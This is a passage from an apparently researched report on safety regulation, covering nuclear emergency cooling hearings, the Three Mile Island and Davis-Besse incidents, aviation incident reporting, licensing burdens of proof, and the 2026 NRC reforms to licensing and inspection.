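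The critics were the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT that knew little about reactor engineering when it began. It raised the issue of emergency cooling at licensing hearings for individual plants. To avoid arguing the same issue at every plant, the AEC held one national rulemaking hearing, which opened in January 1972, took 135 days and produced a record of more than 22,000 pages. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked on the critics' case, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities acting together, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees.

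The coalition could not demand documents or compel witnesses to appear, but it could cross-examine those who came. It also obtained many of the AEC staff's internal memos by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. These showed that Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that analyzed reactor systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had objected to the whole approach four weeks before the criteria came out. They thought nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. Colmar testified that he had noticed the weakness in February 1970, months before the Idaho tests, while correcting Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs.

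Norman Lauben, who had sat on the task force that wrote the criteria, said under questioning that if one variable in the programs were 20% lower, which was within the uncertainty of measurement, a system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed. Asked which of them understood the point better, Hanauer answered, "I think Mr. Lauben does." An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, said that many colleagues shared his doubts. When the coalition's lawyer asked him to back this up, Rittenhouse read 28 names into the record from a list.

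Very little of this knowledge came from new research. The AEC already employed the people who had it, but its senior officials had overruled them or hadn't asked. The hearing added an opponent who had an interest in finding disagreement within the AEC and the right to ask about it.

The dissenters suffered for their dissent. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety research in Idaho, testified that his laboratory had been forced to cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. He believed that AEC headquarters wanted to avoid questions from the public. Haire later lost his post and got another in "program development", though his employer denied that this was a reprisal. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job just before the hearing began. Staff kept sending internal documents to the coalition's lawyer in unmarked envelopes, which was safer than speaking openly.

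The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had pressed for years for realistic tests, but they stayed out of the hearing. The committee's chairman, Siess, told the AEC in a letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that no member should take part and that the committee would advise the public only through written consensus reports. Such reports convey individual members' concerns poorly, and Hanauer conceded at the hearing that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had concerns about the criteria.

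The AEC's final rule, announced in December 1973, made several changes, including lowering the maximum allowed temperature for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Walker calls the revisions small but important. Larger experiments in Idaho, which began in 1978, showed that the fuel stayed cooler than the rule's assumptions implied. So the AEC's leaders were probably right that the existing designs would basically work, but they had no good way of knowing that in 1971.

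### The Reactor Safety Study

An experiment can show whether a cooling system works, but not how often a plant will need it. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the probability of a severe accident. The final version appeared in October 1975, after the NRC had replaced the AEC.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An analyst starts with a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and works backward through every combination of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst then assigns each smaller failure a probability, based on operating records or judgment. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire in a shared cable room also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both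 rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the fire.

A real example occurred while the team was finishing its work. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a lighted candle when he set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

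The study estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its summary presented the danger to the public as very small compared with that from hazards such as fires, dam failures and hurricanes. Critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the team had missed many paths to an accident and that the data did not support the summary. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the method was sound but that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

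The dispute over the total distracted people from a more useful result. The team had found that small leaks, equipment upsets and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident that had dominated the cooling hearings. A single utility could hardly have worked this out from its own records. By the time of the next accident, the finding had been in a published federal report for more than three years, but Walker writes that regulators and industry still assumed a large pipe break was the most likely way to lose coolant.

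### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The steamboat board compared experience from different districts at its yearly meetings. In the 1970s, reactor owners reported malfunctions to the government, but the NRC had no office whose main job was to compare the reports.

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost part of its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling loop. Pressure in the loop rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Water was escaping, but the gauge the operators relied on showed the level rising, because steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water into the tank where the gauge measured it. The operators concluded that the system was too full and shut off the emergency pumps. About twenty minutes later they realized that the relief valve was stuck open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was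 running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

Eighteen months later, on March 28, 1979, the same type of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Again the gauge read high and the operators cut the emergency water, this time to a trickle. But this reactor was at 97% power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

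Several people had seen the danger. Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had looked into the Ohio event, proposed new instructions for operators in November 1977. The following February his colleague Bert Dunn warned that at full power the same mistake could well have uncovered the core. The staff who dealt with customers worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system and damage it. They passed the question to another group, and when the accident happened it was still unresolved and the company had not sent the new instructions to its customers.

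This counts against the idea that manufacturers can do a board's job. The presidential commission on the accident found that relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox's plants, so the company had more information about the problem than any owner. Two of its engineers understood what these failures meant. But the company had other work to do, and warning customers would have drawn attention to a problem with its own reactors.

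The government did little better, as NRC staff treated the 1977 event mainly as a matter for Davis-Besse. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, kept pressing the issue and finally got a meeting with two commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately worked out on paper how a small leak could mislead operators, and had sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. Each of these people understood part of the problem, but nobody was responsible for combining what they knew.

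After the accident the NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to review reports from every plant, and appointed Michelson to run it. Walker describes the office as a belated recognition that similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere without anyone absorbing the information or passing it on. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which studies events at all plants, sends out warnings and evaluates each plant's management. Owners had a new reason to cooperate, because they had seen that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them.

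The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages candor but leaves outsiders unable to judge whether it is strict enough. The NRC publishes owners' event reports, so owners write them knowing that critics and lawyers may read them. Collecting reports also does not ensure that anyone acts on them, as corrosion at Davis-Besse showed again in 2002. A special office is easy to cut once memories of the accident that led to it have faded, because its successes are accidents that did not happen. The NRC dissolved its special office in 1999 and divided the work among other offices.

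### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Equipment failures often leave evidence that an inspector can find, but a pilot who misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and corrects the mistake a minute later may leave none. Often only the pilot knows why the mistake happened, and he or she could lose a license by describing it to the FAA.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Earlier that autumn, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which ran an internal reporting program, and the company warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

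The FAA responded in 1975 with a national program that invited pilots and controllers to report unsafe events and promised them some immunity. Few trusted the program, because the FAA also wrote the rules, investigated violations and suspended licenses, and pilots doubted that it would keep those jobs separate. So the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports, since NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

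A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details from the report, date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name, and return that part as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend their license if the violation was unintentional, the reporter filed within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

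Under this bargain, the FAA gives up some penalties and gets information that it could not get by inspection. NASA researchers who reviewed the first 28,000 reports found that more than 70% involved a failure to pass information properly from one person to another, usually by voice. An airline hears mainly from its own crews, and accident investigators mostly study flights that ended badly, but NASA could read accounts from pilots at rival airlines and from the controllers at the other end of the radio. When a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart or badly placed runway lights, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

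NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem. Because it removes identities from the reports, nobody can later check an old report against other evidence. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to file. If reports of near misses double, near misses may have doubled, or pilots may have read about one and become more alert to them.

NASA conducted about 24,000 telephone interviews with airline pilots in the early 2000s to measure how often such events happened. It then withheld the results. In 2007 it refused an Associated Press request for them, saying they could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. After a public outcry, NASA's administrator disowned that reasoning, and the agency released part of the data on the last day of the year.

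## Licensing: who must prove what, and when

Incident reports give a board evidence about machines already in use. Licensing lets it require the company that knows most about a product to provide evidence before anyone fuels the reactor or takes the drug.

### From application to revocation

TerraPower, an American reactor developer, has completed the first half of the process for a plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, whose reactor is cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. It applied for a construction permit in March 2024. The application ran to 14,000 pages and followed years of discussion with NRC staff, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026). The NRC tells applicants that such early discussions can shorten a review by several months.

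Staff first check whether an application is complete enough to review, which took about two months at Kemmerer. This keeps engineers from starting on an application with major gaps. The NRC starts counting review time only after the check is over, so its statistics on review times exclude it.

In the technical review, specialists examine the design, question the company and do some of their own calculations. They then record their conclusions and reasoning in a safety evaluation. The commissioners make the final decision, and at Kemmerer they voted unanimously for the permit on March 4, 2026. Congress requires a hearing on every new reactor even if nobody objects, and opponents can ask for a contested one.

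An operating license comes with conditions, such as how long the plant may run with a backup pump out of service. To change them, for example to run the reactor at higher power, the owner applies for an amendment and supplies evidence about the change. The license lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 more. In May 2026 the NRC reported renewing the licenses of 18 reactors within a year (NRC, 2026). In a renewal review, the NRC mainly checks whether the owner can manage aging equipment. If the owner applies at least five years before the license expires, the old license stays in force until the NRC decides, so a slow review does the owner little harm.

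In a revocation case, the NRC staff must prove that the company should lose its license. A board can therefore refuse a weak application much more easily than it can later close a plant on the same evidence.

### Making the applicant prove it

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If officials had to prove that a product was dangerous, a company that ran no tests would often win by default. Approval regulation bars a product until the regulator accepts evidence that it is safe enough, so that company could not sell its product and would have less reason to avoid looking for flaws.

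It also discourages some companies from applying. Suppose approval is worth $80 million to a drug company, and the required trial costs $20 million. Safe drugs pass the trial 90% of the time and dangerous ones 20%. A company that is sure its drug is safe expects to gain $52 million by running the trial. A company that knows its drug is dangerous expects to lose $4 million, so it would do better to drop the drug, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what the company knew.

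The law must also settle what happens if the regulator runs out of time. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug after sixty days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey repeatedly found the safety evidence inadequate, and each time the company had to resubmit, which restarted the sixty days. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey had been able to hold up the application without knowing about the defects, because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

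The company had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, which needed no permission at the time, and the drug harmed some babies. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, required evidence that a drug works, and gave the FDA power to stop human trials before they start.

The burden of proof is worth little if officials won't refuse, as the AEC's handling of emergency cooling showed.

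### What the NRC, FAA and FDA examine

A refusal wastes less money, and meets less resistance, if it comes before the applicant has built much.

| Permission | What the applicant must show | Is refusal still cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC construction permit | The site is suitable, and the preliminary design can be made safe | Yes: the company has paid for design work but has not built the reactor |
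| NRC operating license | The finished plant is safe, and the owner can run it | No: the plant is built |
| NRC combined license | The full design, the site and the operating plans are acceptable | Yes, though the company has paid for a complete design |
| FAA type certificate | The aircraft design meets safety standards | Only early on, before the company builds test aircraft |
| FAA production certificate | The factory can reliably build aircraft that match the approved design | Fairly, if the FAA decides before large-scale production |
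| FDA permission for human trials | Laboratory and animal tests support giving people the first doses | Yes: few people have taken the drug |
| FDA approval for sale | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks | Costly for the company, but most patients have not yet taken the drug |

A construction permit lets a company start building before it has finished the design. The commissioners wrote in an order that the Kemmerer permit "does not constitute approval of the design" (quoted in POWER's *A Historic First*). TerraPower expects to finish building the plant by February 2031. It must then file a final safety analysis of the plant as built, and the NRC must decide whether the plant is safe to run.

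It is hard to refuse an operating license once a plant is almost built. In January 1984 an NRC hearing board refused one for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the contractors' work. The owner had already spent billions of dollars. An appeal panel reopened the case, the owner presented new inspections, and the plant had its first operating license by the end of the year.

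The NRC introduced the combined license in 1989 to avoid this problem. The company settles the design and site before building, and the NRC later checks that the finished plant matches what it approved. But a design nobody has built yet tends to change during construction, and changes may need new approvals. Developers of new designs have moved back toward construction permits, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), a paper for a group that promotes advanced reactors.

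For a new airliner, the FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety standards apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features the standards don't cover. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets all of these requirements. The wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. The FAA also expects any failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests can't show this, because 5,000 hours of flying would have only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of encountering a failure that occurs at that rate. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from analysis and component tests, and the FAA has to judge whether that argument is sound.

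Manufacturers often build aircraft for customers before the design has a type certificate. Boeing's 777X first flew in January 2020 and still had no certificate at the end of 2025, when Boeing already had finished aircraft in storage. The production certificate covers the separate risk that the factory will build an approved design incorrectly. In January 2024, a panel blew off a new Boeing 737 because the factory had left out four bolts, and the FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production rate.

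The FDA lets a company test a drug on more people as the evidence improves. To begin human trials, the company submits its laboratory and animal results, and it may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The first trials usually involve 20 to 80 people and look mainly for side effects and safe doses. The next involve up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that the drug works. The last may involve several thousand. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and most of these drop out before the last and most expensive stage.

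Thalidomide shows why FDA control over drug testing matters, although the AI Now Institute treats the later stage of marketing as the point where FDA regulation begins. Even the last trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

### Weighing two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous product or by refusing a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that a product is dangerous, *C* the size of the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit the public loses if the regulator refuses it. The regulator should approve the product if *p* × *C* is less than *B*.

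Suppose a new drug would bring patients $300 million in benefits but would do $5 billion of harm if it has a hidden fatal side effect. The regulator should approve it if the chance of the side effect is below 6%, because 6% of $5 billion is $300 million. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $500 million, so the regulator should refuse.

The regulator can also ask for another trial. Suppose the trial costs $20 million and delays the drug by a year, which cuts its benefit to $270 million. A dangerous drug fails the trial 80% of the time, and a safe one 10% of the time. The regulator approves the drug only if it passes. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice, counting refusal as zero.

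| Chance that the drug is dangerous | Approve now | Refuse | Run the trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250 million | 0 | $211 million |
| 4% | $100 million | 0 | $175 million |
| 10% | –$200 million | 0 | $104 million |

At a 4% chance of danger, the simple rule favors approval, but waiting for the trial is worth $75 million more than approving now. The drug has an 87.2% chance of passing, which gives $235 million in expected benefits. The 0.8% chance that it is dangerous and passes anyway subtracts $40 million, and the trial subtracts another $20 million. With these numbers, the trial is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between about 2% and 19%. Below that range, the delay costs more than the information is worth, and above it, the drug is too risky to approve even if it passes.

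A regulator rarely knows these numbers well. Its officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious, since the public can see the victims of a bad approval but usually can't identify the people a refused drug would have saved. Companies have the opposite bias, because they profit from approval and may not have to pay for all the harm.

### The 18-month limit

President Trump accused the NRC of such excessive caution in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on May 23, 2025. He argued that the agency had guarded against remote risks without properly weighing the downsides, and that other sources of energy also harm people. The order directed the NRC to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months, and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The NRC may pause these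 deadlines only if the applicant is at fault.

Reviews had been slow. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design took almost four years to win its first certification, in 2006, and changes to the design kept it under review until the end of 2011. The combined license for two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took three and a half years, partly overlapping with the design review. The NRC's current targets for review times are much shorter than its April 2024 targets.

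| Type of review | Target in April 2024 | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 36 months | 18 months |
| Combined license | 30–42 months | 18 months |
| Operating license, water-cooled reactor | 42 months | 18 months |
| Renewal, water-cooled reactor | 18 months | 12 months |
| Most amendments to operating licenses | 24 months | 12 months |

These targets are looser than the order because they run only from the end of the completeness check to the staff's final safety evaluation. Under the order, the time runs from the first required step to the final decision. The staff finished their technical review of Kemmerer in under 18 months, but TerraPower got its permit almost two years after filing. The NRC has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a future rule. It has already capped the fees it can charge for a review, so a long review can cost the agency money.

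The NRC issued two more construction permits in 2026. It approved a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, 14 months after starting its review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November it approved four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott, Texas, on time for the 18-month schedule, according to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*.

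Some of the speed came from better organization. Finan found that legal, management and outside expert reviews had at times taken about a third of the schedule, and that the NRC saved months by running them at the same time. Clinch River also had an approved site and could draw on work by Canada's regulator. But comparing these permits with the AP1000 reviews exaggerates the gain, because a construction permit doesn't require a finished design. Some of the hardest questions will come back at the operating license stage, when refusal costs far more. The order also directs the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once construction has begun, which could make it harder to act on problems the first review missed.

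Slow licensing also explains less of the shortage of new reactors than the order implies. The NRC completed combined license reviews for 14 reactors after the mid-1990s, but only the two at Vogtle have started operating. High costs and weak demand stopped other licensed projects. Slow licensing may still have kept some companies from applying.

The deadline is most worrying when a review turns up a question that needs another year of tests. The NRC can still refuse, and unlike the 1938 drug law, the order doesn't make approval automatic. But refusing a project the president wants takes confidence and expertise, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," in testimony quoted by FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The order also cut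 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We are not rushing our work," according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). None of the three plants has run yet, so there is no operating record to test his claim against.

### Part 53

In March 2026 the NRC also finished a new set of licensing rules, Part 53. The older rules, Parts 50 and 52, were developed around water-cooled reactors, and developers of other types had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. Part 53 is optional and covers any type of reactor. The applicant works out what could go wrong with its reactor, proposes measures of the risk, and shows that the design keeps the risk low enough.

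Some fixed limits remain. A person at the edge of a plant's exclusion area must receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours after any accident the plant must be designed to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). That is five times the yearly limit for an American nuclear worker. But the NRC dropped the single-failure criterion, which requires safety systems to work even if any one component fails, however unlikely the failure. Applicants can now rely on a wider analysis of risk, according to the NRC's *Part 53* page. They can also propose a site in a densely populated area by weighing the risks to society against the benefits.

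*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by at least half. The three construction permits of 2026 don't test these forecasts because all came through the older Part 50, although Kemmerer and Long Mott used a risk method that Part 53 builds on.

Considering probabilities can improve a review. The single-failure criterion treats likely and very unlikely failures alike, and reviewers who rely on it can miss a fire that disables two pumps at once. But a probability analysis includes that fire only if the analyst thinks of it, and developers of new reactor types have much less operating data than Rasmussen's team had in the 1970s. The NRC therefore lets these developers use other systematic methods instead of a full probability analysis, which is practical but gives its staff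 more to judge case by case.

The Breakthrough Institute, which favors nuclear power, welcomes the new rules but complains in *Part 53* that they contain no single clear standard for "safe enough". Applicants still carry the burden of proof, and now they must also help define what they have to prove. In August 2026 the NRC was still taking comments on draft guidance about which risk measures it would accept, so the first applicants may strongly influence the standard for later ones.

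## Inspection: seeing what the operator does not report

A license records what an operator has promised, often years before the plant runs. Inspectors check whether the operator keeps those promises, which requires a right to enter. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that American workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer turns them away, but it left an exception for industries that the government has long regulated closely. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC authority to inspect reactors. Inspectors based at a plant walk around without an escort and pull documents from the files themselves, as the NRC told Congress early in the resident inspector program. Outside evaluators of AI companies, by contrast, generally work at the company's invitation.

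An operator who expects a visit can prepare for it. NRC rules therefore forbid plant employees to warn one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Large teams of specialist inspectors announce their visits because they need the plant's engineers and drawings to be ready.

No inspector can check everything. At the invented chlorine plant, four of the twenty relief valves were overdue for testing. An inspector who checks one valve at random has a 20% chance of finding an overdue one. Checking three raises the chance of finding at least one to 51%, and checking five raises it to 72%. If only one of the twenty valves were overdue, an inspector who checked five would have a 25% chance of finding it.

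The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, tells inspectors to choose a "smart" sample of the equipment whose failure would do the most harm, instead of a random sample. This is a better use of a few hours, but if inspectors find no problems, they can conclude little about the equipment they left out. Operators may also learn which equipment inspectors usually pick.

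Records let an inspector review months of work in an afternoon. But an inspector who reads only the valve log won't notice if a technician recorded a test without doing it, so inspectors have to check some of the entries against the valves themselves.

### When cheating pays

Inspectors can also influence plants they don't visit, if operators fear being caught. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation in a given year, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company saves each year by cheating. A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if *p* × *F* exceeds *G*.

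Suppose the chlorine company saves $60,000 a year by skipping its valve tests. Inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing, and the fine is $200,000. The expected penalty is $20,000, so the company gains $40,000 a year on average by cheating. To make cheating unprofitable, the board would have to raise the fine above $600,000 or inspect often enough to catch more than 30% of violations.

The power to suspend a license increases the penalty a regulator can impose. If the plant earns $30,000 a day, closing it for 100 days costs the company $3 million on top of the fine. The expected penalty rises to $320,000, and even a 2% chance of detection would make cheating unprofitable.

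The threat of closure deters cheating only if the company believes it. Closing a plant also hurts its workers and customers, so a board may hesitate. If managers think the board would close the plant only one time in twenty after catching them, the expected penalty falls to $35,000, and cheating becomes profitable again. Boards therefore need penalties they are willing to use that are harsher than a fine but milder than closure.

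The calculation also assumes that managers know they are breaking the rules. Fear of a penalty does much less to make them fix a fault they haven't noticed or have persuaded themselves is harmless.

### Resident inspectors and the Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC started its resident inspector program in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC, they read the control room log, watch operators at work, observe tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Unlike the fee-paid steamboat inspectors, they earn a government salary, and the plant cannot choose them.

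Congress worried early on that resident inspectors might lose their objectivity by seeing the same people every day, and that one person could not know enough about a whole plant. The NRC discourages residents from socializing with plant employees, and sends specialists from its regional offices to inspect what residents know less well. It also limits how long a resident can stay at a plant, and in September 2025 it raised that limit from seven years to ten because it was having trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). A longer stay gives residents more time to learn about a plant, but also more time to get used to its faults.

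Since 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide, based on inspectors' findings, how closely to watch each plant. Every quarter, owners report a set of performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* counts 17. Inspectors also carry out a baseline program at every plant, however good its record. The program covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones, including events that could start an accident, the systems that would contain one, emergency planning, and security.

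When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they first decide whether the problem is more than minor. The company must correct minor problems too, but inspectors normally leave them out of public reports. The NRC grades the rest by color. For many reactor safety problems, the color depends on how much analysts estimate the fault increased the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red.

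The NRC uses the colors to place each plant in one of five columns. A plant with only green results stays in the first column and gets only the baseline inspections. A white result moves it to the second, a yellow one to the third, and a red one to the fourth. Regional offices add inspections in the second and third columns, and headquarters gets more involved in the fourth and fifth, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024). The NRC does not let a plant in the fifth column operate. The columns give the agency several steps between a warning and a closure, but a plant moves only if somebody notices the problem and judges it correctly.

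### Davis-Besse, 2002

The cooling water in many reactors contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. If the water leaks and dries on hot steel, the acid can corrode the metal. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a crack opened in one of the 69 nozzles that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. In March 2002 workers were repairing that nozzle when it tipped. Beside it they found a cavity about five inches across that went through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure, had kept the water in.

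The corrosion had probably been going on for at least four years, while resident inspectors were working at the plant. There were plenty of signs. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors so fast that workers had to change them every couple of days instead of about once a month, as before. Workers also repeatedly cleaned acid off the air coolers. In the spring of 2000, plant staff photographed rust-red deposits running down from the lid, but they did not clean the whole lid before restarting the reactor.

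An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. NRC staff had known about several of these symptoms but had not connected them, and the agency had rated the plant a good performer. The NRC's inspector general later found that in 2000 on-site inspectors had access to the company's report on the red deposits but did not pursue it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in 2004 that the inspectors had lacked training in boric acid corrosion. More visits by the same inspectors might not have helped much, since they needed to know what the rust indicated.

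The NRC had another chance in 2001, when inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles. In August it asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March. It sent the NRC descriptions that overstated how complete earlier inspections had been. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency relied on the company's account of the reactor's lid and accepted a shutdown on February 16 instead. Its own inspectors could have asked to see the lid at the next shutdown.

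In December 2002 the inspector general reported that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC also appeared to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. Doubt about safety counts against the applicant in licensing, but here it had favored keeping the reactor running.

FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case over the false information. The two-year shutdown cost the company far more, over $600 million. A loss that large should deter an operator more than a fine does, but the prospect of it had not made managers look under the deposits, and it may have made them more eager to postpone the inspection.

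### The 2026 cuts to baseline inspections

In March 2026 the NRC approved the largest changes to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. Congress had asked the agency to find improvements in the process in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the president had told it in a 2025 order to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) set out the staff's plan.

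| Area | Hours per site per year before the changes | Hours in the staff's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Companies' handling of problems, indicators, and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a cut of 38%. The commissioners then cut engineering inspections further, from the 175 hours every year that the staff had proposed to 175 hours every three years. In these inspections, a visiting team looks for hidden weaknesses in equipment and design. But the commissioners also kept a smaller version of a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* gives the effect of each decision in hours. Together, the decisions bring the total to about 1,160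 hours, 42% less than before.

The argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer while inspection hours have stayed about the same. King reports that events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and that since 2020 emergency shutdowns have happened at about half their early rate. The average number of findings worse than green each year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver also credits the improvement to equipment that plants added after the Fukushima disaster. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told staff that inspections of mature programs such as radiation protection produced few findings, according to Nilsen's CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*.

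The falls in shutdowns and near misses are good evidence of safer plants, because these events happen whether or not an inspector is looking. The fall in findings is weaker evidence, since less inspection also produces fewer findings. None of these trends shows that the plants would have improved as much with fewer inspections. Inspection hours also varied over time, and Crowell points out in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that they peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012.

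All the commissioners whose votes are discussed here approved the plan as a whole, but Crowell and another commissioner, Matthew Marzano, wanted engineering inspections to stay annual until the NRC had studied the effects. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to judge these inspections by how serious their findings are, because they are meant to show how close equipment is to failing, and a successful one usually produces a minor finding. King's paper itself lists the risk that inspectors will miss some hidden faults. The plan also cuts the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem that inspectors missed at Davis-Besse.

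Another change is that a problem now generally counts as more than minor only if it has had some actual effect, such as making a safety system unavailable. This should make inspectors more consistent, which had long been difficult, but more problems will appear only in the company's own files, where the public cannot see them. Crowell therefore opposed dropping the team that checks how well companies find and fix their own problems. The staff had noted that the procedure for these checks produced 972 findings in ten years, 12 of them white, and that none of those 12 came from the team's visits. Crowell replied that the team's job was to judge whether the company's system worked. The commissioners kept the team but reduced it from four people to two and had it visit every three years instead of every two.

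The NRC also no longer counts a white problem toward closer oversight if the company finds it itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). This should encourage companies to look for such problems, since they can report them without drawing closer oversight. Several white findings together also no longer move a plant from the second column to the third. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, from an earlier vote, objected that no plant had moved that way since 2015, which might mean the rule was working.

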